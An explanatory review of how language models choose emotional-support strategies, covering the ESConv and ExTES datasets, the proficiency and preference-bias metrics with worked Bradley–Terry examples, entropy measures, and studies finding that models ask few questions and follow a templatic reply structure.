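# Narrow repertoires of support strategies in language models, and the preference biases behind them

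## Emotional support conversations and the strategies used in them

Emotional support is talk meant to lessen another person's distress and help them work through its cause. Friends, relatives and counsellors give it, and people now also seek it from chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT. Over a conversation, a good supporter uses several kinds of response, such as asking what happened, naming a feeling, recalling a similar trouble or proposing a next step. Researchers call each of these a *support strategy*. A supporter's *repertoire* is the set of strategies they use and how evenly they use them across many replies. Language models tend to have narrow repertoires: they reassure and advise often but ask few questions. Much of what researchers know about this comes from one task and a few labelled datasets.

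### The task

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2021) defined the task of emotional support conversation. The *help-seeker* arrives with a problem and a negative emotion, rated for intensity from 1 to 5. The *supporter*, a person or a model, knows none of this at the start and has to find out what is wrong, offer comfort, and then help the help-seeker find a way to cope. The conversation succeeds if the emotion is less intense at the end than at the start. The task covers the kind of support that friends and family give each other, and excludes professional counselling.

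Every reply takes two steps, a choice and a wording. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, write them as two draws from a model's probabilities:

*S* ~ P(· | *I*, *C*), then *R* ~ P(· | *I*, *C*, *S*)

Here *C* is the conversation so far and *I* is background from a survey that the help-seeker filled in beforehand. The model uses both to pick a strategy *S*, then writes a reply *R* that follows it. The human supporters did not have this background. Because the model is given the problem, the emotion and the situation, it has less need to ask about them, which may partly explain why models ask few questions.

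An early test by Liu and colleagues suggests that the choice of strategy matters to the person receiving support. Participants chatted with two versions of a small chatbot. One version predicted a strategy from the conversation, and the other picked strategies at random, in the proportions that human supporters use. In 100 comparisons, participants preferred the predicting version 56 times and the random one 36 times, with 8 ties. Both versions used a similar mix of strategies overall, so the difference comes mostly from when they used each one. When participants judged only how well the chatbots comforted them, the predicting version led by 47 to 39, which could be chance.

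### ESConv and its three stages

To train and test such systems, Liu and colleagues built ESConv, a dataset of conversations written by crowdworkers, people who take small paid jobs online. Of 5,449 applicants for the supporter role, 425 passed a tutorial on the stages and strategies, which had a quiz question at the end of each part. Help-seekers chose one of five problems, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and one of seven emotions. About three quarters of the conversations were about something the help-seeker was going through at the time.

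Supporters had to select a strategy before typing each message, and that choice became the message's label. The labels therefore record the writer's intent rather than a later reader's interpretation. Other trained supporters then reviewed about a sixth of the labels, and Liu and colleagues changed 139 of them.

For ESConv, the researchers collected 2,472 conversations and kept 1,053, based on message length and the ratings each side gave the other. One criterion was that the help-seeker's emotional intensity had fallen by at least a point, so the average fall in the conversations kept, from 4.04 to 2.14, is partly due to the selection. ESConv records amateur support that went well. It is a reasonable example to imitate, but it doesn't prove that its supporters chose the best strategy each time.

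The version now in use has 1,300 dialogues and has become the standard benchmark. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field, found 330 citations of it by June 2025. Most of that work assumes one strategy per turn, but Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, found two or more strategies in 17.7% of the 15,325 supporter turns they counted.

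ESConv divides a conversation into exploration, comforting and action. It adapts the helping-skills theory of the psychologist Clara Hill, whose stages were exploration, insight and action. In the insight stage, the helper leads people to understand themselves more deeply, usually by reinterpreting what they feel and do. Liu and colleagues judged this too difficult and risky for supporters without much experience, and replaced it with comforting. They also dropped some of Hill's skills, including "challenging", which means pointing out a contradiction or an irrational belief. A supporter who follows ESConv perfectly will therefore comfort a great deal and seldom challenge, and comparing a model with ESConv cannot show whether it can challenge anyone.

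Neither version requires helpers to follow the stages in a fixed order. Liu and colleagues told their supporters to adapt the order to the conversation. In the sixth edition of the textbook *Helping Skills: Facilitating Exploration, Insight, and Action*, Hill, Chui and Gerstenblith (2024) recast the three stages as goals that a helper can move between.

### The eight strategies

Suppose a student writes, "I failed my chemistry exam and I don't dare tell my parents." The table gives a reply to this message for each of ESConv's eight strategies.

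| Strategy | What the supporter does | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks for information that helps the help-seeker spell out the problem, preferably with an open question | "What are you most afraid will happen when they find out?" |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the help-seeker's account more briefly | "So you have the result, and your parents still think you passed." |
| Reflection of feelings | Describes what the help-seeker feels | "You sound scared, and perhaps a bit ashamed." |
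| Self-disclosure | Tells of a similar experience or a shared emotion | "I failed an exam in my first year and hid the letter for two weeks." |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Affirms strengths and gives encouragement | "Facing up to this takes courage. You'll get through it." |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes a way forward without giving orders | "Maybe you could start with whichever parent is easier to talk to." |
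| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources, or answers a question | "Many schools allow a resit. The exams office will know the dates." |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or does anything the other labels miss | "I'm glad you wrote. I'm here if you want to keep talking." |

The labels classify replies by purpose rather than grammar. Suggestions are often phrased as questions, such as "Could you try to take a few deep breaths?" (an example from Liu and colleagues), and supporters often end a paraphrase by asking whether they have understood. Counting question marks would therefore give a different result from counting replies labeled Question. Self-disclosure poses a separate problem for language models. A model has never failed an exam, for example, so it would have to invent the experience, which may be a good reason for it to avoid the strategy.

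The replies also differ in how much the supporter must already know. Anyone can ask the student what they fear. The suggestion about the easier parent helps only if one parent is easier, and it could do harm if the student has reason to be afraid at home. Liu and colleagues put exploration first because advice from someone who has not yet understood the problem may be irrelevant, offensive or worse.

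### How the mix changes

The right mix of strategies should therefore change as a conversation proceeds, and it does change in the human data. Kang and colleagues cut ESConv into excerpts and sorted them into three test sets, one for each stage. The table gives the percentage of supporter replies with each strategy label in those sets and in the original 1,053 dialogues of Liu and colleagues.

| Strategy | Exploration | Comforting | Action | Original ESConv |
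|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 24.8 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 20.9 |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 16.8 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Reflection of feelings | 16.8 | 18.3 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Self-disclosure | 16.8 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 9.4 |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 7.6 | 24.1 | 21.1 | 16.1 |
| Providing suggestions | 8.4 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 15.6 |
| Information | 6.5 | 6.5 | 18.5 | 6.1 |
| Others | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 18.1 |

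Questions make up a quarter of replies in the exploration stage and 7% in the action stage, while suggestions rise from 8.4% to 24.4%. Affirmation triples between the exploration and comforting stages. A supporter who reassured in every reply would match the human supporters fairly often in the middle of a conversation but rarely at its start.

These figures partly reflect how Kang and colleagues built the sets. They assigned each reply to a stage based on the strategies around it, so an excerpt counted as exploration because it contained many questions. They also held "Others" to about 5%, which inflates the other shares. Liu and colleagues avoided the circularity in assigning stages by splitting each conversation by position alone, and they found a similar drift, with questions clustering early and suggestions coming later. The direction of the change is therefore reliable, even if the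 exact percentages are not. No strategy's share reaches 25% at any stage in any of the three test sets.

### ExTES, and why counts from different lists do not compare

ESConv is small and was expensive to make. In *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write the dialogues instead. They prepared 87 seed conversations from existing datasets and the web, then asked ChatGPT to write new ones on the same pattern, playing both sides and labelling the supporter's strategies. About a thousand of the results served as examples for the next round. The final dataset, ExTES, contains 11,177 dialogues across 36 kinds of situation and cost about $210 in fees. People checked the dialogues and had to correct fewer than one in ten.

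ExTES uses 16 strategies. The most common are emotional validation (19.8%), affirmation (16.9%) and reflective statements (14.8%). It has no label for questions or self-disclosure. The closest label to questions is "clarification", at 2.9%, but this figure cannot be compared with the 20.9% for questions in ESConv to work out how much less often ChatGPT asks questions than people do. Clarification covers only requests that help the supporter understand, and several of the sample replies that Zheng and colleagues give for other strategies also contain questions. Their example of sharing information, for instance, ends by asking whether the user would like to hear more.

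Differences in labelling also distort comparisons of advice. "Suggest options" accounts for 6.2% of ExTES, while "providing suggestions" accounts for 15.6% of ESConv. The ExTES figure rises to 15.0% if it includes collaborative planning, self-care and stress management, which a supporter in ESConv would probably have labelled as suggestions. The apparent gap arose because ExTES divides advice among more labels. The number of labels also affects how large a share each strategy would have in an even spread, which is 12.5% with eight labels and 6.25% with sixteen.

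The order of strategies gives a better hint of a real difference between ESConv and ExTES. Each of the five most common three-step sequences in ESConv includes a question, while the five most common in ExTES combine validation, reflection, empathy and suggestions, with no clarification. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the ExTES sequences that the assistant usually asks questions before it comforts, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures.

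Other studies use different lists of strategies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) distinguishes ten tactics, including questioning, paraphrasing and validation. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, coded twelve behaviours and allowed up to three per turn. They found advice in 58.9% of one model's turns and validation in 55.7%. Because a turn can count towards more than one behaviour, these percentages add up to more than 100% and cannot be compared with shares from ESConv. Studies that use the same label may also mean different things by it. Even within Star and colleagues' study, two people who independently coded "validation" had an agreement of only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparisons between models and people are safest when the same coders apply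 the same list to both.

### Training and testing terms

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on example replies, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar ones. In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, for example, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed a model each conversation up to a certain point and trained it to produce the name of the human supporter's strategy, followed by the supporter's actual reply.

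In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies, a formula or another model gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Zhu and colleagues gave one version of their model a higher reward when its sequence of strategies more closely matched the human supporter's. This reward encourages the model to imitate ESConv, but it doesn't directly measure whether anyone would feel better.

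*Preference optimisation* trains a model on pairs of replies to the same message, with one reply in each pair marked as better. The training aims to make the better reply more likely than the worse one. The marks may come from people, a model or a rule.

A *judge model* is a language model that scores replies or picks the better of two. It is faster and cheaper than a panel of people, and researchers usually check its judgments against a panel's. For *ESC-Skills* (2026), a GPT model scored 100 supporter turns, and three annotators then rated the same turns on empathy, helpfulness and overall quality.

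A *user simulator* is a language model that plays the help-seeker, so that a supporter model can be trained or tested without a distressed person. Some datasets come from such role-play. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025), for example, describes ServeForEmo, a dataset in which one model presents the problem, another selects the strategy and a third writes the reply.

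### Two meanings of preference

The word "preference" has two uses in this field. *Preference bias* is a model's leaning towards some strategies whatever the situation. Kang and colleagues express it as a single number, *B*, which rises as a model's preferences among the strategies become more uneven. A model that reassures the student with the failed exam, and then the next thousand help-seekers as well, has a preference bias whether or not anyone rates its replies. *Rater preference* is the choice that a person or a judge model makes between replies, such as picking a reassuring reply to the student over a question. *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (2023) uses raters' judgements of this general kind, in the form of annotators' labels on about 17,000 supporter replies, which reduce to acceptable or unacceptable.

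The two kinds of preference are also easy to confuse because researchers use the same mathematics for both. The Bradley–Terry model is a method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches, and other researchers use it to model which replies people like. Kang and colleagues adapt it to calculate *B* by comparing the strategy a model chose with the strategy the dataset marks as correct, without using raters. Raters' preferences can still lead a model to prefer certain strategies. If raters regularly pick the reassuring reply and a developer trains a model on their picks, the model may learn to reassure everyone.

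## How a model's leaning towards certain strategies is measured

A model that reassures everyone will be right whenever the human supporter also chose to reassure, so counting correct answers is a poor way to detect a narrow repertoire. Kang and colleagues therefore calculate two numbers from the same test. *Proficiency* (*Q*) measures how well a model's choices match the strategies that ESConv's supporters selected. *Preference bias* (*B*) shows whether its mismatches lean towards particular strategies. Other researchers have adopted both measures, and *Steering the Compass* (2026) applies the calculation behind *B* to the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment for unhelpful thoughts and habits.

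### Proficiency

*Q* starts from an F1 score for each strategy, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a strategy that match the label. Recall is the share of replies labelled with a strategy for which the model chose it.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Q* is the macro F1, the unweighted average of the eight F1 scores, so rare strategies count as much as common ones. Researchers usually multiply it by 100.

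This makes a large difference to the score of a model that uses only one strategy. In a preliminary test by Kang and colleagues, 17.9% of 4,833 replies had the label "affirmation and reassurance". A program that always chose that label would be right 17.9% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's LLaMA2-70B (17.5%). But its F1 would be about 30 for reassurance and zero for the other seven strategies, giving a *Q* of 3.8, while random choice scores about 12. *Q* therefore penalises an extremely narrow repertoire, but a low *Q* could equally come from a model that uses every strategy at the wrong moments.

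Models score low on both measures. GPT-4 chose the labelled strategy 22.1% of the time and ChatGPT 20.5%, compared with 12.6% for random choice. ChatGPT's *Q* was 13.5, barely above chance.

### From mismatches to preference scores

To calculate *B*, Kang and colleagues treat each reply as a match between two strategies, which the model's choice wins and the label loses. They write *w*ᵢⱼ for the number of times the model predicts strategy *i* when the label is *j*. The Bradley–Terry model then gives every strategy a strength *p*, such that strategy *i* beats strategy *j* with probability *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). All strengths start at 1, and a program updates them repeatedly with this rule:

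new *p*ᵢ = [ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ) ] ÷ [ Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ) ]

The numerator adds up the wins of strategy *i*, giving more weight to wins over strong opponents, and the denominator adds up its losses, giving more weight to losses to weak ones. Newman (2022) introduced this rule in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* and showed that it reaches the same answer as the traditional method, sometimes over a hundred times faster. Kang and colleagues run it for 20 rounds, then rescale the strengths so that they average 1. The model favours strategies with a strength above 1.

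Suppose there are only two strategies. The model says "reassurance" 20 times when the label is "question", and "question" 5 times when the label is "reassurance". The first update for reassurance is:

(20 × 1/2) ÷ (5 × 1/2) = 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4

The update for question uses this new value:

(5 × 4/5) ÷ (20 × 1/5) = 4 ÷ 4 = 1

Further rounds leave the strengths at 4 and 1. At those strengths, reassurance should win four matches in five, which matches its 20 wins out of 25. Rescaling the strengths to average 1 gives scores of 1.6 and 0.4.

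*B* is the standard deviation of the scores. With *N* strategies and an average of 1, the formula is:

*B* = √( Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − 1)² / *N* )

Both scores in the example lie 0.6 from the average, so *B* is 0.6.

### Why correct choices do not count

The example left out the model's correct choices because they don't affect the result. Its *B* would be 0.6 whether it had also made ten correct choices or ten thousand. A correct choice counts as a match between a strategy and itself, which adds *w*ᵢᵢ/2 to the numerator of the update rule and *w*ᵢᵢ/(2*p*ᵢ) to the denominator. Once the scores have converged, the numerator equals *p*ᵢ times the denominator, so *w*ᵢᵢ/2 appears on both sides and cancels.

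A very accurate model can therefore have the worst possible *B*. For example, a model tested on 100 replies for each of the eight labels might get every reassurance label right and make one mistake in each of the other seven groups, always by choosing reassurance. It would be right 793 times out of 800. But reassurance would have won all seven of its matches, and Newman points out that a competitor who never loses gets an infinite strength. After rescaling, reassurance would have all of the preference and the other strategies none.

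If the program keeps the correct choices in its sums, they slow the updates, and this model's scores would still be well short of the extreme after 20 rounds. The published *B* of an accurate model may therefore depend on whether the program keeps those choices.

Newman avoids infinite strengths by giving every competitor one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. In the two-strategy case, this would lower *B* from the maximum of 1 to 0.48 for a model with a single mistake, but only from 0.60 to 0.57 for the model with 25 mistakes. The procedure Kang and colleagues describe does not include this correction.

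### What a *B* of zero means

When all the scores are equal, the update rule reduces to the number of times the model chose a strategy divided by the number of times that strategy was the label. The scores stay equal only if this ratio is 1 for every strategy. *B* is therefore zero when the model uses each strategy exactly as often as the human supporters did, regardless of when in the conversation it uses them. A model that gave advice at the start of each conversation and asked questions at the end could have a *B* of zero.

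*B* measures how far a model departs from the mix of strategies in the test data, so using all eight strategies equally does not give a score of zero. A program that picked among them at random, with equal odds, would overuse the ones that people seldom choose. With the labels in the preliminary test, its *B* would be about 0.47, the same as LLaMA2-70B's. The score also changes with the mix. On the three stage-based test sets taken together, where "Others" makes up only 2.6% of the labels, the same program would score about 0.91.

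Kang and colleagues also found that models are more proficient at the strategies they favour. Across eight models, the correlation between a strategy's preference score and its F1 ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, and they conclude that high preference leads to high proficiency. Part of this correlation comes from how F1 is calculated. If a program ignored the conversation and chose questions 10% of the time, its recall for questions would be about 10%. If it chose them 50% of the time, its recall would be about 50% and its F1 would also be higher, even though it was no better at identifying when a question was appropriate.

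### The ceiling, and how to read published values

*B* is greatest when one strategy has all of the preference. Its score is then *N* and the other *N* − 1 scores are zero. The favoured strategy lies *N* − 1 above the average and each of the others lies 1 below it:

*B*² = [ (*N* − 1)² + (*N* − 1) ] / *N* = *N* − 1

The maximum is therefore √(*N* − 1), which is 1 for two strategies, 2.65 for ESConv's eight and 3.87 for ExTES's sixteen. A value of 2 would be severe on ESConv but only about half the maximum on ExTES. The table compares some published values with these maximums. All the models chose strategies from a prompt, without further training.

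| Study and dataset | Model | *B* | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, ESConv | LLaMA2-70B | 0.47 | 18% |
| Kang and colleagues, ESConv | ChatGPT | 1.38 | 52% |
| Zhou and colleagues, ESConv | Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.22 | 84% |
| Zhou and colleagues, ESConv | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.34 | 88% |
| Zhou and colleagues, ExTES | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.85 | 99% |
| Zhou and colleagues, ExTES | Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.87 | 100% |

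Qwen, in the last row, must have used at least three strategies correctly, although its result looks like that of a model that gave the same answer every time. Zhou and colleagues report that its *Q* on ExTES was 13.57, and with sixteen strategies, perfect performance on one of them adds at most 6.25 to *Q*. Qwen's *B* reached the ceiling because almost all its mistakes were in one direction.

Values of *B* from different studies are hard to compare even when the dataset is the same. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on ESConv, using equal numbers of examples for each strategy, and measured a *B* of 0.36. *FiSMiness* (2025) reports 0.78 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 for its own method, which plans support step by step. Zhou and colleagues found 1.30 and 1.79 for two fine-tuned models. The models, training examples and test sets all varied between studies, so the 0.40 is only weak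 evidence of improvement over Zhou and colleagues' 1.30, though it is good evidence of improvement over the 0.78 in the same paper.

### Entropy and the spread of usage rates

Two simpler measures use only how often a model chooses each strategy and ignore the labels. *Strategy entropy* is calculated from the shares *u*ᵢ of all choices that go to each strategy:

*H* = −Σᵢ *u*ᵢ log₂ *u*ᵢ

One measure is the entropy of the model's strategy choices, which is zero when the model always chooses the same strategy and reaches its maximum of log₂ *N* when it uses all *N* strategies equally. The maximum is 3 bits for eight strategies and 4 bits for sixteen. The other measure is the standard deviation of the usage rates, in percentage points, which is zero when the model uses all strategies equally.

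The next table applies all three measures to the usage rates and preference scores that Kang and colleagues published for their preliminary test.

| Who or what chooses | *B* | Entropy (bits) | Spread of usage rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv's human supporters | 0 | 2.91 | 4.2 |
| A roll of an eight-sided die | 0.47 | 3.00 | 0 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.47 | 2.71 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1.35 | 1.73 | 19.1 |
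| ChatGPT | 1.38 | 1.78 | 19.9 |

All three measures clearly separate GPT-4 and ChatGPT from the human supporters, so the choice of measure hardly matters for these two models. It does matter for choosers that are already fairly balanced. The die ranks first in the table by entropy and spread, even though its choices are unrelated to the person in distress. *B* ranks the human supporters first, but only because it uses their habits as the standard.

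Attempts to improve a model can also make one measure better and the other worse. In *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested strategy planners, separate components that choose a language model's next strategy. One planner had a lower *B* than a plainly prompted model (1.20 against 1.38), but less than half the entropy. Entropy also has to be compared with its maximum, which depends on the number of strategies. Huang and colleagues report one entropy value of 3.26 for emotional support, which is impossible with eight strategies. It requires at least ten, and the maximum *B* would then be 3 or more.

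Zhou and colleagues use "entropy" for a different measure. They ask a model for ten replies to the same conversation and measure how much the chosen strategy varies among them, dividing by log *N* so that the result lies between 0 and 1. This measures the model's uncertainty about one conversation. A model that chose the same strategy in all ten replies to each conversation would have an entropy of zero, even if it used all eight strategies equally over a thousand conversations.

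When a reply can have several labels, a larger spread of usage rates can mean either a narrower repertoire or more strategies per reply. If one supporter used the same mix of strategies as another but fitted twice as many into each reply, every rate would double, and so would the spread. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark in which people and models answer the same conversations, reports a spread of 16.3 points for people and 20.8 for GPT models, a difference that could have either cause.

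None of these numbers shows which strategy a model favours. A model that asked questions in 60% of its replies and almost never reassured could have the same entropy as one that did the reverse. Telling them apart requires the scores or usage rates for individual strategies.

### Is there one correct strategy?

*Q* counts a model's choice as wrong if the human supporter used a different strategy. This assumes that each turn has only one correct strategy, which ESConv itself gives reasons to doubt.

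One reason is that many supporter turns combine strategies. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, point out that the usual test splits these turns into pieces and has the model write one piece at a time. The model may therefore have to continue a supporter's unfinished message without being told that it is unfinished. For example, if the supporter reflected a feeling and then asked a question, a model that sees the reflection and starts a new reply can lose marks for misunderstanding the task.

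Bai and colleagues instead ask for the whole turn and compare its full sequence of strategies with the human supporter's. They count exact matches and give partial credit based on how many changes would turn one sequence into the other. This fixes the problem of split turns, but it still accepts only one sequence as correct. GPT-4o matched that sequence exactly 9.3% of the time, and their best specially trained model did so 19.1% of the time. Even so, they conclude that the strongest language models outperformed the human supporters on the task.

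That result is less strange if the human reply is often not the best one, and HEART supports this possibility. It took 280 moments from ESConv, added 20 in which the help-seeker is hostile, and compared replies from different sources in pairs. ESConv's original replies came last of 18 entries, behind all 16 models and new replies written by people. They won 11.2% of their comparisons and had a rating of 1343, where the average is 1500. The best of three new human replies to each conversation came ninth, with 1510, so the poor result applies to ESConv's original replies and not to human support in general.

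Exact agreement with a supporter's strategies is a poor guide to the quality of support. GPT-5 came first in HEART with a rating of 1612, but when Zhu and colleagues tested it on ESConv, its sequence of strategies matched the supporter's exactly in only 0.67% of turns. Length explains part of this contrast. Replies in HEART were meant to be one to three sentences long, whereas on ESConv GPT-5 wrote far longer replies than the supporters, and a long reply rarely contains exactly the same strategies as a short one.

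HEART does not show that the supporters chose the wrong strategies. Its judges compared whole replies, and a reply that asks a sensible question can lose to one with a worse idea but better prose. The models were also instructed to acknowledge feelings, unlike the original supporters. The benchmark deliberately uses moments that "admit multiple plausible supportive strategies", so it provides little evidence about turns where one response is clearly needed.

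An experiment by Kang and colleagues comes closer to testing the strategy alone. They had ChatGPT write replies using either the labelled strategy or a random one, and people rated the replies from 1 to 5. Replies using the labelled strategy averaged 4.06, and those using a random one averaged 3.92. For LLaMA2-70B, the averages were 4.02 and 3.87. A random choice among the eight strategies differs from the label about seven times in eight, yet it lowered the average rating by only about 0.15 points. The label seems to matter more for avoiding bad replies. Raters gave fewer than 3 points to 16.7% of ChatGPT's ordinary replies, but to only 3.8% of those written with the labelled strategy. The labels therefore carry information about what suits a conversation, even though many other choices are acceptable.

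Interpreting *Q* requires knowing how often two good supporters who read the same conversation would choose the same next strategy. If they agreed only 30% of the time, a model that matched the label 30% of the time would be doing as well as a person. No published study appears to report this figure. Star and colleagues found low agreement on validation, but they measured whether two readers give the same label to an existing reply. HEART found that people agreed 79.5% of the time on which of two replies was better, but they could agree on that and still have written something else themselves. HEART's data could be used to calculate how often supporters choose the same strategy, since three people replied to each conversation and a language model labelled the strategies in their replies.

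The lack of a single right answer affects *B* less than *Q*. Suppose a question and a reflection would both suit a certain kind of moment, and supporters choose each half the time. A model that does the same will often miss the label, which lowers its *Q*, but it will miss equally often in each direction, so its *B* won't rise. A high *B* shows that a model's overall mix of strategies differs from that of ESConv's supporters, even if many of its individual "errors" were reasonable replies. The supporters' mix isn't necessarily one to copy, since they were amateurs whose own replies did badly in HEART.

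## What strategies models use, compared with people

Researchers have studied which strategies a model favours in two ways. Some ask the model to choose the next strategy from a list, and others prompt it without mentioning strategies and then label its replies. Both methods suggest that models ask too few questions. How much models differ from people in other respects depends heavily on which people the researchers compared them with.

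### Choosing a strategy from a list

Kang and colleagues gave eight models descriptions of ESConv's eight strategies and two examples, then had them choose a strategy for each excerpt in the three stage-based test sets. The models were ChatGPT, GPT-4 and six models with downloadable weights, all current in 2023. They preferred different strategies, and a model tended to do best in the stage whose strategies it preferred. Most did better in the comforting or action stage than in exploration.

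GPT-4 was the most proficient of the eight models, but it had low preference scores for the exploration strategies and did worse on the exploration test set. LLaMA2-70B had more even preferences and performed more consistently across the three stages. Kang and colleagues conclude that a strong preference for certain strategies makes a model unreliable, because it will do badly in any stage that calls for others.

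As with the scores for single strategies, part of this link comes from how the measures are calculated. GPT-4's low preference for exploration and its low score in exploration are largely the same finding.

The test also forces a model to pick one label at a point in a conversation that other people have steered. A model might choose "question" from a list but rarely ask one when it writes freely. Labelling the replies a model writes is a more direct way to find out which strategies it uses.

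### Ten tactics in replies to Reddit posts

The most detailed comparison of this kind is *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, which covers 3,265 replies by six models and 1,290 by people. It divides replies into ten tactics. Seven resemble ESConv's strategies: paraphrasing, validation, empowerment (praising the person's strengths), advice, information, self-disclosure and questioning. The other three are emotional expression ("I'm so sorry"), reappraisal (offering another way to see the situation) and assistance (offering to help personally).

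In the first of its two studies, 27 freelance writers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to posts from a set of 101 Reddit posts. The researchers asked them to write as a close friend would. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 answered all 101 posts as "a peer supporter". Human coders then labeled the tactics in the replies phrase by phrase.

The second study used 1,000 other posts and newer versions of the three models. Each human reply was the post's top-voted comment of at least 100 words. This time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the replies. Its labels for the first study's replies matched the human coders' fairly well on self-disclosure (an F1 of 0.83) and questioning (0.81), but less well on validation (0.59) and reappraisal (0.45).

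The table gives the percentage of each model's replies that contained the three most consistently reported tactics.

| Tactic | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 100 | 100 | 97.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 95.2 |
| Validation | 90.1 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 96.0 | 89.1 | 94.6 |
| Advice | 96.0 | 89.1 | 99.0 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 81.0 |

Almost any reply that mentions the person's situation contains some paraphrasing. In "it's understandable that you're angry with your sister", for example, "it's understandable that" counts as validation and the rest as paraphrasing. The freelance writers paraphrased in 91.0% of their replies and gave advice in 88.6%, close to the models' rates for both.

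The differences are clearer in the tactics that models rarely use. GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in 5.9% of its replies, Llama 3.1 in 10.9% and Qwen2.5 in 0.9%, all less often than the writers did. These rates are low even though the coders also counted indirect questions and the first half of suggestions such as "Have you tried talking to someone?" None of the three models disclosed a personal experience, whereas the freelancers did in 17.2% of their replies and the Reddit commenters in 68.2%.

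The GPT and Llama models gave much less advice in the later study than in the earlier one. The newer versions may advise less, but the two studies also used different posts and labelling methods, so the cause is unclear.

### The template

The researchers also recorded the order of the tactics and looked for a *template*, a fixed order of moves that many replies share. They gave each tactic a letter and wrote the template in the notation that programmers use to search text:

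`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The letters stand for emotional expression (X), paraphrasing (P), validation (V), empowerment (E), advice (A), information (I) and reappraisal (R). The symbol `^` marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean "any one of these", `?` makes the item before it optional, and `+` means "one or more" of the item before it. So `[PV]+` matches any run of paraphrasing and validation, such as P, VP or PVPV.

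Here is an invented reply to the student who failed a chemistry exam and is afraid to tell their parents:

| Words | Tactic | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry to hear that." | Emotional expression | X |
| "You failed the exam, and now you're scared to tell your parents." | Paraphrasing | P |
| "Anyone would be nervous." | Validation | V |
| "You could ask the exams office about a resit." | Advice | A |
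| "Many schools allow one." | Information | I |
| "One exam won't decide your future." | Reappraisal | R |
| "When you're ready, try telling one parent first." | Advice | A |

The reply's sequence of moves is XPVAIRA. The opening of the template, `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`, matches X, then PV, skips the optional item and matches AI, which covers five of the seven moves, or 71% of the reply. The next two blocks match R and the final A. The reply ends before the template does, but the researchers still count it as a match because every move fits.

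Someone might answer, "I failed chemistry too, and I hid it for two weeks. What do you think your dad would say?" This reply starts with self-disclosure, which isn't in the template, so it fails to match at the first move.

The next table shows the percentage of replies that matched the opening and the percentage that matched the template as a whole. The last column gives the average percentage of a matching reply that the template covered.

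| Writer | Match the opening | Match the template | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 61.0 | 40.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| Reddit commenters | 11.7 | 6.4 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9 | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9 | 82.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 81.1 |

The researchers developed the template using the first study's replies, so it was likely to fit them well. The template still matched 60–83% of the models' replies in the second study, which is a fairer test.

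The template is less strict than it looks, however, because the blocks after the opening alternate between `[VXER]+` and `[AIP]+`, which together contain all seven letters. After a matching opening, a reply can use the seven tactics in any order and still match. It fails only if it asks a question, discloses an experience or offers personal help before completing all the blocks.

The match rates therefore depend mostly on how a reply begins and whether it includes any of the three tactics that models rarely use. Since 68.2% of the Reddit comments contained self-disclosure, their match rate of 6.4% may reflect the choice of tactics more than their order. Removing those three tactics from every sequence and comparing the rest would test order alone. The existing figures support the narrower conclusion that models usually start by acknowledging the person's situation or feelings and then move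 to advice or information, while Reddit commenters seldom do.

### Narrow within a reply, or across replies?

A supporter could be narrow by using few tactics in each reply, by using the same tactics in every reply, or by always putting them in the same order. These models use about as many different tactics per reply as people do, or more, so they aren't narrow in the first way. In the first study, freelance writers averaged 5.5 different tactics per reply, and the three models averaged 5.1 to 5.5. In the second, Reddit commenters averaged 4.3, and the models averaged 4.6 to 5.5.

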